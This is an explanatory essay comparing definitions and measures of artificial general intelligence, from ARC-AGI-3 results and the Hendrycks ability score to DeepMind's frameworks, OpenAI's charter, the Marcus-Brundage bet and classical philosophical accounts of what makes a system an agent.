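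The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that these choices guarantee high human scores, penalize performance below the human level and hide performance above it. The first complaint is fair about the headline. The squared penalty also makes a moderately inefficient system look much worse than it is. ARC Prize softened the standard in April 2026 by changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median player, because one lucky run could otherwise determine a level's score.

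### From under 1 percent to near saturation

The table shows the leading scores through 2026. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal prompt and lets it carry forward its own notes. The provider scaffold uses the model company's features for keeping hidden reasoning and compacting long histories.

| When | Model | Score | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
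| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own, with similar features to the provider scaffold |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not specified |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not specified |
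| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Provider |

Most of the dated scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list the scaffold. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scaffold for GPT-6.2 Astra. The 38.3 percent is OpenAI's figure, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Even the comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 is uncertain, because OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about the test setup. ARC Prize may have run Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude already had.

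With the standard scaffold, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent and Astra scored 99.9 percent. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that those scores came from different scaffolds. The improvement was large with either scaffold and took about two months.

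The failures in spring suggest what had to change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what an action did without working out how it helped to win. They mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Breakout or other games from their training, and wasted actions as a result. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, then failed the next level, which required a correct understanding of the controls.

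GPT-6 Astra made much better use of its observations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which planned moves remained. With the provider scaffold and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

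ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Success at static puzzles was a poor predictor of whether a model would understand a game's mechanics. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

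### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency requirement on ARC-AGI-3, but the benchmark's games cover only a small part of the skills a human can acquire. They have deterministic rules, a narrow format and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove that AGI had been achieved.

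In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) also called the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He thinks the main unknown is how robustly Astra will be able to build models of its surroundings in open-ended tasks.

This reasoning is consistent with Chollet's formula, in which a score applies only to a specified scope of tasks. But ARC Prize now has less evidence that AGI does not exist than it had in spring. When it released the human data, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and called the dataset "the receipt". The leading models have since closed the gap with humans that the data showed.

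*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats Chollet's 2024 proposal that AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. To show that AGI has not arrived by this test, someone has to produce another such task. ARC Prize is considering recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation as subjects for future benchmarks. Ordinary people cannot demonstrate recursive self-improvement in a 90-minute session, so a benchmark for it would apply a different standard.

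### Whether pretraining counts as experience

The action count starts with a model's first move in a game, so it leaves out the model's training. Any claim that a language model learns as efficiently as a person depends partly on whether that training should count.

Chollet's formula accounts for a model's training data whether the system under evaluation is the trained model or the learning method that produced it. For the trained model, the relevant knowledge it has kept counts as priors. For the learning method, the relevant information in the training data counts as experience. Priors and experience both appear in the denominator, though the totals can differ because a model does not keep everything in its training data.

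The ARC-AGI-3 score has no term for priors. If the earlier example also left out priors, the quick learner would score 3, the slow learner 1.2 and the well-prepared learner 6. The well-prepared learner would move from joint last to first without learning any better.

ARC Prize tries to solve this problem by designing games to require only core knowledge, which people and models both have, so that extra knowledge should give a model little advantage. The human participants also had years of experience with objects and screens, and probably with games, so it would be unfair to count all of a model's earlier training and none of theirs.

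The earlier benchmarks show how training can defeat such a design. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. They infer that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. Even without the private puzzles, a company can have a model generate millions of similar ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until the private puzzles are no longer very new. Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened, by accident or intention, but could not measure how much it helped.

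The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ more from the public ones, partly to prevent this. The technical report still warns that developers could train on large numbers of generated look-alike games. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not estimate how much such training, if any, contributed. ARC Prize's testing policy does not limit the computation used to pretrain models in the submissions it verifies.

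Prior knowledge can also enter through the scaffold. Researchers built a scaffold using knowledge of a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet's rule excludes scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark and allows general features available to every customer. The rule does not cover knowledge in the model's weights.

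More training does not always help, as shown by the models that misidentified new games as Breakout. Some systems solve puzzles with no pretraining. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts from random numbers and trains on a single puzzle at a time. It solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on one graphics card. Leading language models are far more skilled and now solve 98.5 percent, but Chollet's formula could rate CompressARC higher on the puzzles it does solve because it uses no outside data. Its designers' choices about the network's structure would still count as priors.

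Whether to count pretraining depends on what someone wants to compare. A company choosing an agent for unfamiliar work mainly needs to know how much new experience the trained system will require. Astra has matched people on this measure in one class of games. A researcher comparing ways of learning has to count pretraining too. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also cautions that similar action counts do not show that people and models learned the same abstractions.

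Wang's and Bennett's definitions would also require counting the resources used during the game. The test that produced Astra's 96 percent result cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or roughly $315 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

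## General intelligence as matching human abilities or human work

ARC Prize uses human players to decide how many actions a game should take. Other definitions go further and use people to decide what a general intelligence must be able to do. One approach tests an AI system on each of the mental abilities that psychologists measure in people. Another checks whether the system can do the work that employers pay people to do. The two approaches can give different results, because a program that never acts without instructions might pass every ability test and still be unable to hold a job.

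### A score built from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to about a century of test results. Factor analysis finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at arithmetic are usually good at algebra too, but no better than others at keeping a beat, arithmetic and algebra go in one group and rhythm in another. The theory puts one general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

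An older version of the theory had 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and drew their ten from the rest. They wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 percent of the total score, split among smaller tests. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 percent, deduction and theory of mind 2 percent each, and planning and adaptation 1 percent each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper carrying a can of mouldy crisps to the till is likely to know about the mould. The adaptation test is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to infer the unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

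| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

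The largest gap is in long-term memory storage. In a typical question, the system must repeat an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, or describe the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system without this ability to a person with amnesia, who has to learn the context again in every conversation.

The paper also describes the usual remedies, a long context window or a search through stored documents, as "capability contortions", meaning strengths that cover for a weakness. It suggests using a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience instead. This makes it unclear how to grade an agent whose scaffold saves notes and looks them up the next day. The agent could give the right address, which is all the question requires, but by a method that the paper regards as a substitute for memory.

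The paper describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may arrive at different totals. As of August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent score is therefore for a system from 2025, a year older than the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that some system will score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

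### How the averaging rule changes the score

Ten equal shares add up to an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system with 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth scores 90. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so the same system scores

$$(100^9 \times 0)^{1/10} = 0$$

The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores, is even stricter. The table gives all three for a system with nine perfect scores and one weak ability.

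| Score on the weak ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules nearly agree about a moderate weakness and diverge as it approaches zero, where GPT-5 stood on memory storage.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates progress because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable storage. Fourati uses a family of averages that includes all three rules,

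$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0. Fourati's coherence score is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (The 58 comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores.)

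Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number because the formula doesn't work with zeros when $p$ is negative. As a result, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0. With the same GPT-5 results, making that number a million times smaller would cut the geometric mean to about 4 and lower the coherence score too.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were 10 or 18 percent depending on the version. GPT-4's 7 percent is also close to its 6 percent on a set of hard reasoning questions. These matches are weak evidence, since the share of puzzles solved is a different quantity from the share of human ability. The argument that abilities depend on each other is a better reason to distrust the arithmetic mean.

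All the averages give the same result at 100 percent, the score at which Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system AGI. The choice of average matters for anyone who uses a lower threshold. With an arithmetic mean, a system could reach Khoja's threshold of 95 percent with nine perfect scores and 50 percent in memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total score can hide a critical failure, and recommend publishing the whole profile beside it.

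A system's score also depends on how abilities are divided and weighted. The older 16-ability list treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas the AGI score counts them as two. Merging them again would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 61 percent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight in its measure of generality. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50 percent on that measure but could get 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score.

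### DeepMind's levels and cognitive profiles

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a framework that separates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likens the framework to the standard levels of driving automation.

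*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that this scheme can describe the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" while placing the general-purpose systems of about 2024 at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". The framework treats autonomy separately, so a highly capable system might still act only when asked. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme has several levels of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". They proposed five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

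DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the levels with a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues but has no separate entry for mathematics or reading. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism, so an agent that consults its own notes could do well.

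An evaluation has three stages:

1. The evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that the system cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent party checks them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.
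3. The evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty.

The faculty scores are not combined into a total, so the problem of averaging across faculties does not arise. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but the people the system beats at memory may not be the people it beats at reasoning. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it is still less than half. A system above the median on all ten faculties is therefore more consistently able than a typical person.

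The framework cannot yet be used to judge a real system, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Good tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for designing them.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To be autonomous, a system must complete work without a person directing each step. Hendrycks and colleagues have no such requirement. Planning is worth 1 percent of their score, so a system could reach 99 percent without being able to plan.

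The phrase "economically valuable" changes which tasks count. A system does not need to appreciate music or understand a film unless somebody would pay for it, but it may need skills that few well-educated adults have, such as surgery or tax law. The charter also does not exclude physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. They reject economic value as a test of general intelligence because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They call a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people "Replacement AI".

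The meaning of "most" depends on how jobs are counted, just as the ability score depends on how abilities are averaged. Suppose an economy has 60 workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 who earn $100,000, and an AI outperforms only the better-paid group. It has surpassed people in 40 percent of jobs, but those jobs account for 69 percent of wages. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test by Anthropic's Ben Mann that weights jobs by money. An AI passes for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without realising it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted this way.

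The charter doesn't mention cost either. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a more exact definition used by a forecasting panel called LEAP. The AI must outperform the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In LEAP's survey of its members in April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining the term, so nobody can say in advance what would prove it wrong.

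One way to measure progress toward general intelligence defined this way is to test AI on samples of real work. The University of Sydney (2026) describes GDPval, a benchmark that uses work products such as project documents and data analyses instead of exam questions. A good document is evidence that a system can do a valuable task, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because someone else chose the task and specified the result.

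### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies had opposite interests in what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

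The charter's wording was too vague to settle the matter. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test was easy to state, but profit also depends on prices, competition and costs, and is a poor measure of the range of a system's abilities. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

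The amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 appears to have removed the issue. Microsoft has a licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause is no longer in effect, but they inferred this from a summary of the terms, not from the contract itself. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that OpenAI published new principles in the same week that put less emphasis on a future AGI. However, the 2018 charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

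Companies may also prefer definitions that suit their products or legal interests. Fletcher and Khan call such definitions political instruments and note that a contractual threshold can reward delay and ambiguity. Elon Musk, for instance, claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

A fixed list of tasks avoids some of this vagueness. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it cannot. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, they agree that success would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

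Four of the tasks are ones that they would expect of ordinary adults, two require expertise, and four are at the limit of human ability:

- **Ordinary:** follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Expert:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
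- **Exceptional:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turn mathematical proofs from natural language into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges chosen by both sides will decide. They may allow some tailoring to a task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but the tasks should not need ten completely separate systems. The judges can also credit a feat that is technically feasible even if no company has attempted it.

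A system that does all six of the ordinary and expert tasks must also do two of the exceptional ones to pass, so almost no human could pass. A system could also fail two of the ordinary tasks and pass by doing all the others. Counting tasks, like taking an arithmetic mean, lets exceptional ability make up for a basic weakness. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task but do not settle it, because those games share a narrow format and the bet covers almost any game.

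### Which people set the standard

"Human level" refers to quite different people in these definitions.

| Definition | People used as the standard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-ability AGI score | A well-educated adult, highly proficient in every area | 100 percent |
| "Competent" level in *Levels of AGI* | Skilled adults | 50th percentile on most tasks |
| DeepMind's 2026 profile | Adults with at least upper secondary education | No single pass mark |
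| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", not further specified | Outperform them at most economically valuable work |
| LEAP forecasting panel | The top 10 percent of experts | Outperform them on 90 percent of non-physical work |
| Ten-task bet | Ordinary adults, experts and the most accomplished people | 8 of 10 tasks |

An AI can be above human level at a task by one definition and below it by another. Suppose an AI drafts contracts better than 90 percent of adults but worse than 90 percent of lawyers. Its drafting would count as a strength in DeepMind's 2026 profile but a failure by LEAP's standard. *Levels of AGI* would also rate it below "Competent" if "skilled adults" means people with the relevant training.

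The ten-ability score sets a higher standard than its description suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent means mastery of every area they test, and that a college degree alone would not guarantee it. Their example questions are also in English and reflect particular cultures. A well-educated adult from outside the US might not know the aims of the US civil rights movement, a sample general-knowledge topic.

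Burnell and colleagues chose a broad sample to capture the full range of human ability, and required secondary education because real work often depends on it. This sample is a reasonable standard for comparing AI with the public, but an employer replacing a specialist would learn more from a comparison with specialists.

### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in models

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues highly for measurability because it draws on a century of work on test construction. But psychologists developed those tests for people. Factor analysis groups abilities by how people's scores vary together, and models' scores may vary together differently.

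GPT-5's profile gives a reason to expect this. It scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for long-term memory storage. People acquire general knowledge by storing what they learn, so a person's high score for general knowledge is evidence that they can store long-term memories. GPT-5 acquired its knowledge during training, through a process it could not use afterwards.

The results for working memory support the same conclusion. In people, limited working memory restricts reasoning. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for remembering and rearranging short lists of text, yet GPT-4 got 0 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 got 7. A person has to hold the list in mind, but a language model has it in its prompt throughout the test, so the task may reveal a limit in people that models do not have. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but their scores show why we can't assume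 a test measures the same thing in models as it does in people.

A test can also measure something other than the ability it was designed to measure. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures its ability to search, not its memory. If the system's training data contained the questions, the quiz may measure recall of the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones to detect this. Reaction-time tests partly measure the speed of the servers that run the system.

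A list of human abilities may also leave out abilities that matter. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems perceive their surroundings by laser or generate images directly, which no person can do. Leaving out such abilities does no harm when testing whether AI can do what people can, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's, which is supposed to apply to any agent.

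Even a valid test of a faculty would not show how much that faculty matters in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still need to demonstrate such links. Fletcher and Khan doubt that benchmarks can do this, because benchmarks usually set well-defined problems, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing.

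One partial remedy, which Burnell and colleagues recommend, is to measure each ability with several kinds of task and check whether the results agree. The results can differ widely. For example, Inkling 2 Small did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games, although both require working out unstated rules.

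## What classical definitions require of an agent

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent's policy, and OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", but neither gives a test for whether a system is an agent at all. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many such tests. All of them classify people as agents, but they differ on whether simple machines qualify.

Two machines illustrate the differences. One is a thermostat that turns a boiler on when the room falls below 19°C and off when it rises above 21°C. The other is a chess program that looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. It does not learn, and it starts its search from scratch every turn.

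### Perceiving and acting

*Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of a widely used AI textbook, gives the broadest definition. An agent is anything that an observer can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". Effectors are the parts that act, such as hands, motors or a screen. The chess program and the thermostat both fit this definition, and Roli's slides based on the textbook, *Intelligent agents*, list the thermostat as an example. Even a clock fits, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig accept this because they treat "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else.

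Classical definitions require much more of an ideal rational agent than of an agent in general. An ideal rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected score on some performance measure, given everything it has perceived and any knowledge its designers built in. Because the standard is expected rather than actual success, someone who crosses an empty street to greet a friend acts rationally even if a door falls off a passing airliner and crushes them. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking acts irrationally, because looking first would have improved their chances.

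An outside observer chooses the performance measure, and the agent does not need to contain it. A calculator's square-root function performs ideally without representing accuracy as a goal. The observer can choose a bad measure. A cleaning robot scored on the dirt it collects could do well by bringing dirt in and sweeping it up.

By this standard, the thermostat may be closer to ideal rationality than the chess program. The thermostat is doing as well as possible if no other way of switching the boiler would keep the room closer to the right temperature. The chess program sometimes plays a losing move that a deeper search would have rejected.

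Both machines have little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which is the extent to which a system's own experience determines its behaviour. Their extreme case is a chess player that looks up every move in a table, which would need about $35^{100}$ entries. The player would have no autonomy, because its designer would have worked out every move in advance.

### A policy in a Markov decision process

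Reinforcement learning puts the same picture into mathematics. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which they write as a list of five things, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. For the thermostat these could be:

- $S$, the possible states: the temperatures the room can have.
- $A$, the possible actions: boiler on or boiler off.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
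- $R(s, a)$, the reward: say, 1 for each minute in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and 0 otherwise.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect from a given starting state, after discounting:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

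With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.81 if it arrives two steps later and 0.59 if it arrives five later. The best policy has the highest value in every state.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Legg and Hutter let each action depend on the whole history, whereas a Markov state must contain whatever part of the history still matters. If radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, for example, the state must include their heat as well as the room temperature. In chess, the state must include whether the king and rooks have moved as well as where the pieces are, because a player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved.

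The reward is part of the task, and the agent is whatever supplies the policy. Any rule for choosing actions counts as a policy, even a thermostat rule that never turns the boiler on. The thermostat and the chess program are therefore both agents, and they are ranked only by how well they perform. Decision theorists have also proved when a system's choices are consistent enough to count as maximising something, which is relevant to the later discussion of language-model agents.

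### Running over time with an agenda

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that definitions this broad include every computer program, since anyone can call a program's input perception and its output action. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it will sense later.

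A payroll program does not qualify as an agent for two reasons. Its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts from a menu usually fails to qualify for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might qualify.

Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent's "own agenda" may come from its designer, so a thermostat qualifies as an agent. They accept this result and remark that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition.

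Whether the chess program counts as an agent depends on how someone runs it. If it stays on for a whole game and reads the opponent's moves itself, its moves affect the positions it later faces, so it is an agent. If a user enters one position, collects one move and closes the program, it is not an agent, like the payroll program, even though the code that picks the move is identical. Agency in this sense is a property of a system running in a particular environment. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot whose only sensors are cameras, which stops being an agent in the dark.

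Franklin and Graesser also allow agents to contain other agents. Sumpy, a program that looked after a computer's files, had separate parts for wandering through folders, compressing files, making backups and going to sleep when the computer was busy. They counted each part as an agent because it sensed and acted independently, and they counted Sumpy as a whole as an agent too. Under their definition, there can be several correct ways to draw an agent's boundary within the same system.

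### Taking the initiative

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of early research on software agents, describe a "weak" notion of agency with four properties:

- **Autonomy:** the system works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of language.
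- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not simply respond to events.

Autonomy here means independence from an operator, so the thermostat has it, though it has almost none in Russell and Norvig's sense. It is also reactive, but it takes no initiative and does not communicate. The chess program comes closer because it works towards a goal several moves away, but it acts only on its turn, and exchanging moves is hardly communication in the intended sense.

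*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* excludes a similar system, a program that shows an icon when new email arrives. The program is autonomous and responds to its surroundings, but it lacks the flexibility the paper requires of an agent. This flexibility again includes initiative and social ability.

The stronger notion of agency also describes agents in terms that people normally use for minds. Wooldridge and Jennings sort these into attitudes that carry information, such as belief and knowledge, and attitudes that guide action, such as desire, intention and obligation. They suggest that an agent needs at least one of each.

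Almost anything meets that condition if it only has to be describable in those terms. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is pointless because everyone has a simpler mechanical one. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms such as "belief" and "desire", an idea they took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

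### Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the electrical effects through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions, but the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the computer has information about the board and aims to win, works out the most rational move, and predicts that the computer will make it.

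In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned this method of prediction into an account of what beliefs are. On this account, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations, and there is nothing more to having them.

This seems to count too many things as agents. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that the prediction adds nothing, since everyone already knew the lectern would not move.

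A harder objection, from Robert Nozick, is that Martians with a perfect grasp of physics could predict people without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps people have beliefs only from the viewpoint of less clever observers. Dennett answers that such Martians would miss a real pattern. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market. On Dennett's view, observers can choose which stance to take, but how well that stance predicts is a matter of fact.

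The thermostat barely passes because, although the intentional stance predicts when it will turn the boiler off, little about its internal states concerns heat. The same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some information about geography, and the ability to buy fuel. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and there would be more reason to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of a room.

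*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a sharper limit, the "unity condition", under which an explanation in terms of belief and desire is justified when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does, whereas an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals.

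### Acting for reasons and keeping to plans

Many philosophers require more than successful prediction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson both held that acting intentionally means acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both with the standard conception of action, and Davidson with the groundwork for the standard theory of action.

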